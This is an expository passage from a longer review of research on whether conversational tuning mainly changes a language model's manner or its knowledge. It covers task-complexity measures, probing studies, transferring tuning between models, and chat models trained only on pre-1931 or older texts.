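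The two sides of this dispute often mean different things by "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity that anyone can bound by experiment. They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs and outputs, how often each input occurs, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at score $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches that score:

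$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it has to cope with ordinary English as well as arithmetic. The second definition lets the program use a model with weights $\theta$ for free:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

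$P_\theta$ is the program with access to the model. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex on their own but need only a short program given a pretrained model.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote real ones and measured those. The true minimum may be lower. They built the programs in three ways:

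- A prompt program holds a compressed prompt, with a few worked examples, and puts it in front of each question.
- A data program holds compressed training examples. When it runs, it unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers.
- A parameter program holds a small set of extra weights, already trained, and adds them to the model.

The length includes the Python script and everything in it, but not standard software libraries. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, data among the medium-length ones, and parameters among the longest. Three familiar arguments for the hypothesis can therefore be compared by program length: that a few examples are enough, that few weights need to change, and that a prompt can be enough.

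The experiments tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on school mathematics (GSM8K), English-to-French translation, and instructions that software can check, such as "use only lowercase". Most used each model as it was after its first stage of pretraining, which for Olmo 3 was before the stage that added instructions and reasoning traces. On their own, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes, most of it the script itself) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program, the size of one image from a standard photo dataset, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

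Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to answer the earlier critics. They say their version of the hypothesis is compatible with the power law that Raghavendra and colleagues found, because a high score may need far more information than a decent one. They also argue, against Chen and colleagues, that there is no reason to confine the superficial part to the last layer. Training that layer in Olmo 3 7B produced a program that was neither short nor accurate.

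They then compared models at different stages of training. With randomly initialised weights, no program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% in mathematics. With pretrained weights, the best program reached 67.6%, but it was about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) long. Once the model had also gone through SFT and reinforcement learning, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes brought almost no further gain. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

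### A short program need not be a matter of style

The definition measures how much information a model still needs, not what kind. A 151-kilobyte file can hold more than 3,000 sentences the length of "The Peace of Westphalia was signed in 1648", even without compression. A useful procedure can take only a few dozen bytes, such as "Count everyone who needs a seat", which would fix the coach problem. A program that faithfully imitates one writer's habits might be long, even though it would add only style.

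So the short programs support the hypothesis's claim that most of what these tasks require comes from pretraining, but not its claim that the rest is format.

The finding that post-training shortens the program a model needs to perform well has a similar gap. The program could be shorter because post-training made the model's existing abilities easier to use, or because it taught the model something the program would otherwise have had to supply. The second explanation is plausible because, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out, the post-training data of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training material for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test. For Olmo 3 7B, the pretrained results show that the model lacked at most 625 kilobytes of the information needed to score 67.6%.

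SmolLM3 fits the summary less well. The best mathematics score found for it with any program rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after. The pretrained model needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach 58.4%, which is roughly the size of the whole model and enough to store a new value for every weight. Post-training therefore raised the best score found as well as reducing the program size needed to score well.

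Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained the extra weights on 395,000 mathematics problems, but only the finished weights count towards the length.

### Information that a model's answers do not use

Scores alone don't show whether a model lacks some information or has it and answers wrongly anyway. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) separated these cases by looking inside six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, showed what information could be read from the model's internal state. The relative probabilities of two answer words showed which answer the model would give.

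Laubrock scored both with $d'$ (d-prime). It is 0 if the scores for two kinds of item overlap completely, rises as they separate, and is negative if the kind that should score higher scores lower on average.

One test used true and false statements with a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The probes separated true from false perfectly in all six base models, but the answers of two base models scored far below the maximum of 4.54. OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and Apertus, a Swiss model, scored −0.88. Both nearly always answered "False". After SFT, OLMo 2 rose to 3.36 and Apertus to 4.54. On positive statements about a wide range of facts, the two base models' scores were already closer to the probes' scores, and tuning changed them much less. One would expect this pattern if tuning gave the models better access to information they already had.

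Post-training can also worsen a model's access to what it knows. When Laubrock asked the models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, the probes did well on chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but the models' answers were often near chance or in the wrong order. Post-training lowered the answers' $d'$ by 0.34 on average, though the drop depended on the model and the wording of the question. Only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type got worse under all three wordings.

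The probe results show that clues to who wrote each text survive inside the models, but not that the models connect those clues with authorship. The probes had learned from correctly labelled texts, and classifiers that only counted words did about as well.

The results give the superficial alignment hypothesis mixed support. Probes trained on a base model mostly still worked on its tuned version at the positions of the text itself, so tuning had left much of the model's internal representation of the text unchanged. But tuning also changed how accurate the answers were, so its effect went beyond format.

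The change also began early in the network. Laubrock built hybrids from the lower layers of one version of a model and the upper layers of another. On the textbook summaries, replacing the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers with tuned ones cut the base model's score from 0.43 to −0.50. Some hybrids scored higher or lower than both of their source models, so these figures show only roughly where the change begins.

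For negated statements in OLMo 2, tuning changed the representation of the statement as well. Laubrock copied the tuned model's activations into the base model at layer 12, only at the words of the statement, and this produced 82% of the improvement. When the statement came before the question, the same copying produced 75%, so the tuned model must have encoded the negation differently before it read the question. In some models, including both Gemma 3 models, the probes also recovered less information about authorship after tuning, at the position where the answer begins.

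The direction of the change seems to depend on the training examples. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock searched it and found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test the effect of such examples, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled news texts by people and AIs. With the labelled texts, the model's $d'$ was 2.18 on newspaper articles and −0.58 on chat messages. Without them, it was −0.06 and 0.04. The model applied the clues it had learned from news to chat messages, where they suggest the wrong author. The 20,000 conversations alone barely changed its judgments. They did not reproduce the decline that followed OLMo 2's official fine-tuning on about 940,000, and the cause of that decline is still unknown.

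## Adding a conversational manner to a model that already has the knowledge

If conversational tuning mainly gives a model better access to what it learned in pretraining, the change it makes to one model might also be useful to another. Several groups have tested this by computing the change in output probabilities, weights or activations and adding it to a model that never went through the tuning.

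### Multiplying output probabilities

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, asked what one would get by combining a large model's pretraining with a small model's tuning. Their derivation starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward $r$ for each answer but pays a penalty for moving away from its base model:

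$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the base model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best solution is

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The equation also works backwards. For any tuned model and its base, setting $r = \beta \log(p_{\text{tuned}}/p_{\text{base}})$ makes the tuned model the exact solution, even if its developers never used reinforcement learning. The exponential is then just the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which records what the tuning changed.

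Emulated fine-tuning takes this ratio from a pair of small models and multiplies a large base model's probabilities by it, one token at a time:

$$p(y_t) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\; p_{\text{large base}}(y_t) \cdot \frac{p_{\text{small tuned}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{small base}}(y_t)}$$

Every probability here depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. Rescaling at each token is an approximation, since the exact method would require summing over all possible answers.

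Suppose someone asks "Where was Marie Curie born?" and there are only three possible next words. The numbers are invented.

| Next word | Large base | Small tuned | Small base | Ratio | Large base × ratio | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.75 | 0.525 | 0.67 |
| 1867 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.08 |
| Paris | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.200 | 0.25 |

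The large base model has learned the birthplace but would probably give the year, as an encyclopedia entry might. Tuning has made the small model far less likely to answer a "where" question with a year, and applying its ratio to the large model has the same effect. The combined model then answers Warsaw, because the large model gave Warsaw three times the probability of Paris.

The ratio is still higher for Paris than for Warsaw, so it transfers the small model's error as well as its conversational manner. If the large model had given Warsaw a probability of 0.21 and Paris 0.19, the combined model would have ranked Paris higher.

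Mitchell and colleagues tried the method on three model families: Llama 1 (with Vicuna as its tuned version), Llama 2 and Falcon. The small models had 7 billion parameters and the large ones between 33 and 180 billion. The test prompts were 256 everyday requests to a chatbot and 256 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and estimated how likely it was to satisfy a critical user.

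The results are on a scale where 0 is the small tuned model and 1 is the large tuned model. A large base model combined with a small pair's ratio scored nearly 0.7 on factuality. A small base model combined with a large pair's ratio gained more in helpfulness. Scaling up pretraining therefore mostly improved factuality, and scaling up tuning mostly improved helpfulness.

GPT-4's fact-checking was only moderately reliable. On 100 answers from another model, it agreed with crowd workers 61% of the time about whether an answer contained any error. It found errors in about half of the answers, so agreement by chance would be about 50%. When Mitchell and colleagues rechecked 30 of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. That suggests GPT-4 was wrong on about 9% of all the answers, not counting those where GPT-4 and the crowd workers were both wrong.

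Mitchell and colleagues also blended the ratios from two 7B models, one tuned only for helpfulness and the other only for harmlessness. By changing the weight on each ratio, they could move smoothly between the two kinds of behaviour without further training. Using a 70B base model improved the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the same formula on standard benchmarks, where most scores don't depend on a judge's impression. They took the difference between the tuned and untuned 7B versions of Llama 2 and added it to the 70B base model. Averaged over five measures, this closed 88% of the gap between the base model and Meta's 70B chat model. In school mathematics it closed only about half of the gap. The base model solved 9.6% of the problems, the combined model 32.0% and the chat model 51.8%. The small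 tuned model solved 23.0% by itself, so adding the larger base model helped.

Liu and colleagues also looked at which tokens the method changed most. In equations, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of the equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where it states the result. They take this as a sign that tuning affects reasoning and style more than knowledge. But part of the difference may arise because the base model already gives the next number a probability close to 1 after "3 × 48 =", which leaves little room for an increase.

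*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) applied the method byte by byte instead of token by token. The modified Llama 3.1 consistently beat both the base model and the small tuned model used to modify it.

### Adding a difference in weights

One can also subtract a base model's weights from those of its tuned version, number by number, and add the result to a third model of the same shape:

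$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{recipient}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength and is often 1. Unlike emulated fine-tuning, this produces a single model that runs by itself.

In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) made a Chinese chatbot from Llama 2 13B. They pretrained the base model on a further 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, then added the difference in weights between Meta's chat and base models. GPT-4 gave the result 7.03 out of 10 on 80 translated questions. A version that instead had supervised fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese examples scored 6.13, and a version with both scored 7.37.

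After Huang and colleagues added the difference to a second Chinese model, it wrote only 65% of its answers to the 80 questions in Chinese, and only 21% of its answers to a set of safety prompts. Meta's chat model had learned its conversational manner largely in English, and the subtraction did not separate the manner from the language. Halving the difference restored the Chinese but cut the quality score from 7.07 to 4.61. Half the difference worked well when the recipient model had already had SFT in Chinese. That model scored 7.89 and answered entirely in Chinese.

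Later researchers have moved such differences between successive versions of a model, like Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, according to *GIFT*'s (2026) survey of earlier work.

In *Reasoning Vectors*, Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) tried the same with reasoning. They took two public versions of Qwen2.5 trained on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning, and subtracted the first from the second. The subtraction was meant to cancel what both had learned from the problems and leave only the effect of reinforcement learning. They then added the difference to the ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models. They also tried putting "Think step by step" before each question.

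| Test | 1.5B: original | 1.5B: difference added | 1.5B: added, with prompt | 7B: original | 7B: difference added | 7B: added, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 45.1% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 55.3% | 58.9% | 60.3% |
| Python functions | 54.9% | 57.1% | 59.2% | 76.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| Science questions | 25.6% | 27.1% | 27.2% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Hard logic and tracking puzzles | 6.7% | 16.9% | 19.0% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 28.7% |

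Programming improved even though the difference came from mathematics training, and a difference from training on code also improved mathematics, by 2.1 points. This fits the idea that the transferred ability was partly a general procedure. The small model also kept an advantage of about 3 points when Zbeeb and colleagues added typos and irrelevant numbers to the mathematics problems or shuffled the sentences in them.

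The evidence is also limited because each figure comes from one run. No column shows the original model with the prompt, so the prompt alone might account for the extra gain in the third and sixth columns. The largest improvement, on the puzzles, may come partly from answering in the expected form. Three of the five types of puzzle offer a choice of answers, and guessing on those would score about 10% overall, so a model that scores 6.7% probably often fails to answer in that form.

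Zbeeb and colleagues also subtracted the difference from the 1.5B model, and its mathematics score fell to 33.4%. They read this as evidence that the difference contains reasoning ability. But many changes to a model's weights will damage it, and they did not test a random change of the same size for comparison.

*Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) uses the same kind of subtraction to bring reasoning to Japanese models. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) tries a harder transfer, to diffusion language models. These models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, in a flexible order, instead of writing from left to right. Developers often make them by training an ordinary base model further to fill in blanks. Qin and colleagues took the difference between the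 chat and base versions of Qwen2.5 7B and added it to Dream-7B, a diffusion model made from that base.

| Version of Dream-7B | Following instructions | Competition mathematics | Python functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.7% | 20.8% | 59.3% |
| Base plus Qwen's difference | 59.2% | 40.2% | 62.7% |
| Dream's own tuned version | 63.0% | 38.4% | 57.1% |
| A blend of both | 72.8% | 45.0% | 58.7% |

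So a change that Qwen had learned while generating text from left to right still worked in a model that generates text differently. Results in other models were mixed. In DiffuCoder, a diffusion model for programming, the same method slightly lowered two of three scores. A diffusion model for long reasoning rose from 5.8% to 21.2% on the 2024 AIME competition, but its own training had brought it to 71.7%.

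Qin and colleagues also found that the transfer works only if the recipient descends from the base model on which the tuning took place. When they reversed the transfer and added Dream's tuning to the ordinary Qwen base model, its school mathematics score fell from 62.5% to 56.0%. They think this is because Dream's tuning relies on changes from the conversion to diffusion, which the ordinary model lacks. The models also need matching weights, although one recipient had extra weights, which Qin and colleagues left unchanged. Zbeeb and colleagues add that the models must share a vocabulary.

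The change must also be fairly small. Differences from extra pretraining on mathematics or code, which were 70 to 82 times as large as those from tuning, did not transfer well. New knowledge may be harder to transfer this way than manner or procedure, but the size of the change alone could explain the poor result.

In the same paper, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary model and its diffusion counterpart on the same 100,000 mathematics examples and compared how their weights changed. The similarity between the two changes was 0.009, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet the two changes affected the diffusion model's activations in much more similar ways. So many different weight changes may bring out roughly the same ability, and finding one of them does not show where in the weights the ability is.

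### Directions for style

Activations are easier to connect with a particular style, since one can compare them directly as a model writes in that style and in its normal way. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, gave chat models 10,000 instructions twice, once normally and once with a request for a style such as poetic or sad. The average difference in activations gave them a direction $\hat r$ for the style. They then edited each weight matrix $W$ that adds to the model's running activations:

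$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

The product $\hat r^{\top} W$ gives the matrix's existing output in the style direction, and the edit adds $\alpha$ times that output. Xu and Sheng usually set $\alpha$ between 1.1 and 1.4, which more than doubles the output in that direction and leaves it unchanged in orthogonal directions.

The experiment covered eight styles, including two languages, on Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 judged that 95% of the edited model's answers had the right style, and the average quality score fell from 7.89 to 7.13. Asking for the style in the prompt did better on both measures (99% and 7.62), but the instruction takes up room there.

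Knowledge scores fell slightly. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, Llama 3 went from 69.2% to 68.8% and Qwen2.5 7B from 70.1% to 69.4%. Scores on six of the seven benchmarks fell by between 0.5 and 1.2 points in each model, and scores on the seventh, TruthfulQA, fell by 3.4 points in both. On a scale up to 1, scores for toxic language rose from 0.11 to 0.16 in Llama 3 and from 0.10 to 0.20 in Llama 2, mostly because styles such as pessimism use harsher words.

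The edits could not make a model an expert. When Xu and Sheng tried to create a botanist specialising in subtropical orchids, the answers were inconsistent and lacked the expertise that a prompt could bring out. This may be because the formula only amplifies what the model already writes in one direction.

Making a model's manner less agreeable may also leave its factual accuracy unchanged. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) adds directions for characters such as a sceptic or a judge to a Qwen model's activations, to make it less likely to agree with whatever the user says. With either character, the model still gave the correct fact on all 16 test claims, half of them true and half false. But a model with a perfect score on 16 claims could still have an error rate above 10%, so this test could easily miss a loss as small as the ones Xu and Sheng found. In one example about an opinion, the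 model with the sceptic direction wrote "I must respectfully disagree" but chose the same answer as it had without the direction when it had to pick from fixed options.

The familiar AI prose style has a direction too, at least in some models. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* had base and tuned models continue the same passages of human writing. Pangram, the most accurate of the AI-text detectors it used, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. Some of this gap came from differences in prompt format, but three pairs of models still differed by 31 to 90 percentage points when given identical prompts.

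As few as 25 passages were enough to estimate the direction. Removing it lowered Pangram's detection rate by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of the 11 tuned models. In the four models where the paper tried random directions, removing one never lowered the rate by more than 1.6 points. But in Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, removing the estimated direction lowered the rate by only about 6 points. Either the style in these models doesn't depend on a single direction, or the method failed to find it.

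Removing the direction also made the writing worse. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the edited continuations 0.76 points lower than the unedited ones for fluency and 0.74 lower for relevance. The base models scored much lower still, 1.69 and 2.82 points below the unedited continuations. The edited models therefore kept most of the relevance gained from tuning, even without the style. Removing the style may do more harm than these averages show, because the edit barely changed the style of two of the five models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The paper concludes that the direction is not purely stylistic, since removing it more forcefully further reduces fluency and relevance.

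### What the knowledge tests measure

Xu and Sheng's edits lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Liu and colleagues' method raised Llama 2 70B's share of truthful answers from 60.0% to 92.3%, compared with 85.8% for Meta's own chat model. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary tuning may damage knowledge by changing the weights, which their method leaves unchanged.

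A change in manner could explain much of both results. On this test, the words that Liu and colleagues' method boosted most appeared in phrases such as "is a common myth" and "There is no scientific". Truthfulness kept rising as they applied the small models' change more strongly, even though the large model's weights stayed the same. The share of informative answers peaked at less than half the normal strength, perhaps because the model declined more questions beyond that point. A model can score well on truthfulness by contradicting the question or refusing to answer. Likewise, the loss of 3.4 points after a style edit need not mean that the model lost any knowledge. Xu and Sheng suggest that the edit made it more likely to make unsupported claims confidently.

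Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU have the opposite weakness. The model only has to pick an option, so its style barely affects the score, and the test would miss a fact that the model gets wrong only when it answers in verse. Xu and Sheng's quality scores are based on full answers, but GPT-4 combined accuracy, detail and style in one number. On Huang and colleagues' test of Chinese knowledge, their model scored 25.9% before they added the chat difference and 26.9% after. Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25%, so the model showed almost no knowledge to begin with, and the result is weak support for their conclusion that it kept its knowledge.

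Even with better tests, these methods could not separate manner from content by themselves, because they transfer whatever a stage of training has changed. Liu and colleagues, for example, used theirs to transfer newer facts to GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021. They trained a small Llama model on news articles about a set of quiz questions and applied the resulting change in probabilities to GPT-3.5, which raised its score on those questions from 54.2% to 56.5%.

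The transfers show that developers can separate pretraining from tuning, at least within a family of related models, and recombine them with most of the benefits of both. They don't establish whether the tuning part is free of factual content. To test that, researchers could ask the large model open questions on subjects the small one gets wrong, such as Curie's birthplace in the example above, and check whether the small model's errors transfer along with its conversational manner.

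## Chat models trained only on old texts

A vintage language model makes this kind of check easier. Its developers pretrain it only on text from before a chosen date, so the base model should have no information about later events. If the finished chatbot mentions one, the developers can look for the source, which may be a stray modern document in the pretraining text or the tuning that trained the model to converse.

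The developers also have a practical reason to separate how a model talks from what it knows. They want it to answer questions like an assistant, but nearly all examples of assistants doing so are recent.

### Talkie, a model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because American works from before then are out of copyright.

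They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web pages. Talkie came close to its twin in language understanding and numeracy but did worse on knowledge. The gap shrank by about half when they left out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. They suspect that badly scanned text and differences in subject matter explain much of the rest.

Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on examples made from old reference books, because ordinary chat examples would have introduced modern facts and habits. They used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, whose regular structure makes it easy to turn an entry into a request and an answer.

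Preference training came next. Talkie answered newly generated prompts, such as requests to summarise a document, and a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the answers. On prompts held back from training, Sonnet's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Some of that rise may reflect Sonnet's particular preferences, since the same model supplied the training signal and the ratings. Finally, Levine and colleagues had talkie chat with another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6, and fine-tuned it on a selection of those chats.

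### A leaked fact and a borrowed habit

Talkie has some knowledge of events after 1930. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what laws he signed, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three acts from the New Deal. Roosevelt might have been a guess, since he was already governor of New York in 1930, but the acts can't have been. (It dated two of them to 1935, although all three are from 1933.) The model also has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations.

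Levine and colleagues attribute this knowledge to pretraining. An old book can have a modern introduction or footnotes, and a catalogue can give the wrong date. Their filter discarded documents that contained anachronistic sequences of words, but some such documents got past it.

The leaked facts don't appear in every answer. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that when someone asked talkie whether a second world war was coming, it replied that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". A few conversations without anachronisms are therefore weak evidence that a model has no later knowledge.

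An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, also picked up a modern habit during preference training. It began answering in listicles, the list-shaped articles common on websites. It wasn't given lists to copy at that stage, since it wrote all the answers itself and the judge only chose between them. A slight preference for lists, repeated over many prompts, could have been enough. Old books contain lists too, and the feedback presumably made an occasional habit common.

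A judge that only chooses between answers can do little to add a fact, because the model has to produce the fact first. But it could make talkie repeat a leaked fact more often. If talkie sometimes named Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and sometimes Herbert Hoover, a judge with modern knowledge would probably prefer Roosevelt. Modern facts could enter more directly through the chats with Claude Opus, which contain Claude's own words. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern AI makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and they hope to use vintage models as judges instead.

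### Screening modern examples by date

An older approach starts with modern examples and removes any with modern content. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built a family of small chat models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They wanted to test how well news predicts share prices, which requires a model whose training data doesn't reveal what happened next.

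GPT-4.1 read each training example and flagged anything that first appeared, or first became important, after 1999. The researchers told it to flag any doubtful example, and they kept only the examples that passed with the highest confidence score, about 425,000 pairs of prompts and answers.

To check whether later text had leaked into the training data, He and colleagues gave each model a list of three successive presidents and asked for the next. The models were right in 67 of 83 cases within their cutoffs and in none of the cases after them. The test was narrow, and the models were weak in general. The 1999 version's answers beat those of a small modern chat model only 12.6% of the time, and the 2024 version's did so 16.8% of the time. He and colleagues attribute this mostly to pretraining, in which the modern model saw about 31 times as much text.

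The screen filters examples by subject, regardless of how they are written. GPT-3 had generated about 67,000 of the surviving examples, so a model with no facts from after 1999 learned to answer partly from text written by an AI of the 2020s.

### Answers built from the words of a source

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, argue that removing modern facts is not enough, because modern word choice and associations remain. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters. They pretrained it on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library.

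They tuned it with a method they call lexical grounding. Each training answer $y$ comes from a source passage $p$ and has to satisfy

$$\text{words}(y) \subseteq V(p) \cup A$$

where $V(p)$ is the set of words in the passage and $A$ is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. A program discards answers that break the rule, with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors. Suppose the passage describes scouring a copper kettle with sand. An answer may tell the reader to scour the kettle with sand, but not to sanitise it.

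The rule makes it hard, but not impossible, to include a modern fact, since "second", "world" and "war" were all ordinary words in 1913. It also doesn't check the order or layout of the words, so an answer arranged in a modern way could pass.

Luo and colleagues made two training sets. The first follows LIMA's recipe of a thousand carefully chosen examples, plus 30 dialogues. Half the dialogues come from parliamentary debates of the 1850s and 1860s, with the replies copied word for word, and half from catechisms and writers such as Dickens. The second set has 287,860 examples. To produce it, they trained their own 1913 base model to write a question for a given answer, then ran it on a large stock of grounded answers.

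The training data still depended partly on modern models. Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the thousand examples, which people reviewed for anachronisms, and the question-writing model learned from those instructions. Language models also ranked the candidates for the small set and filtered the large one. Since SFT normally trains a model only on the answers, TypewriterLM probably learned to respond to Claude's phrasing but not to write it. The filtering is harder to rule out as a modern influence, because talkie's lists came from a model that only chose between answers.

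### Testing for later events

To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They removed events whose descriptions revealed the year and events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, could not explain and date correctly, which left 1,744. They then described each event to the vintage models and asked what it was and when it happened.

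Gemini marked the answers in two ways. The strict mark required the right year and some correct information beyond the description, while the relaxed mark required only the extra information. A high score on events before a model's cutoff shows knowledge of history, but any score above zero on later events suggests a leak.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
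|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, tuned | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, small set | 1913 | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, large set | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, tuned | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Tuning greatly improved the models' answers about events they could have read about, much as it improved the answers to true-or-false questions in Laubrock's tests. Talkie's relaxed score on later events also rose, from about 3 events out of 1,025 to about 9. Claude did not necessarily supply those facts, because a model that gets better at answering questions will also use more of the facts that leaked into its pretraining data.

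The low rates on later events are only partly reassuring. Talkie scored 0.0% on the strict mark but can name New Deal legislation, so the test misses some leaks. TypewriterLM recalled only 20.3% of events before its cutoff, so it would presumably miss most leaked events too. If it recalls leaked events at that same rate, its 0.6% score on later events implies that about 3% of them leaked into its training data. The true figure could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an earlier one.

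Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks to the pretraining text. TypewriterLM dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, probably from a volume in a series on American mineral resources. The filter had used 1882, the year the series began, as the volume's date. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from the journal of the House of Representatives, which has been published since 1789.

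Dating is harder still when books carry no year. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to train a Classical Chinese model only on texts from before 1840. Liu at first dated many of the books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines, which placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. Given a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, the resulting model continued with the next, which began after the cutoff. Liu rebuilt the collection, but a search for clues that the cleaning rules had not used still found at least four books from after 1840. Modern style also entered through pretraining, because twentieth-century editors had punctuated all the texts.

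### What the restriction on words achieves

GPT-1900, a smaller vintage model by another developer, was tuned on answers that modern models had written freely. It leaked no more than TypewriterLM did in the test on events, so there is no sign here that unrestricted modern answers bring in many facts about later events, at least of the kind found in a timeline. Luo and colleagues were also trying to keep out modern style and values, which this test doesn't measure. They say that leaked social values would be hard to detect.

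The restriction doesn't seem to reduce the ability to follow instructions much. On 376 prompts suitable for a historical model, GPT-4o-mini chose TypewriterLM's answers over GPT-1900's 46.5% of the time when TypewriterLM was tuned on the small set and 42.0% when it was tuned on the large one. On instructions that a program can check, neither version differed significantly from GPT-1900. But TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, so similar results may hide some loss of ability. GPT-4o-mini may also favour a modern style, which would lower TypewriterLM's score.

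Style also affects scores on tests that seem to measure only ability. HellaSwag asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues selected questions on timeless topics and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of them in older English, so that baking cookies became "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The rewriting can't simply have made the questions easier or harder, because the scores moved in opposite directions.

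### Asking a modern model to write from 1884

Another approach is to prompt a model trained on modern text to sound old. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 866 questions from 187 texts to test how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930.

Each question specifies a setting. One asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the best answer is the one Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have given in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had founded a college long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. A British report of 1882, which credits Macaulay, is just as authentic in style but is the wrong answer for Basu.

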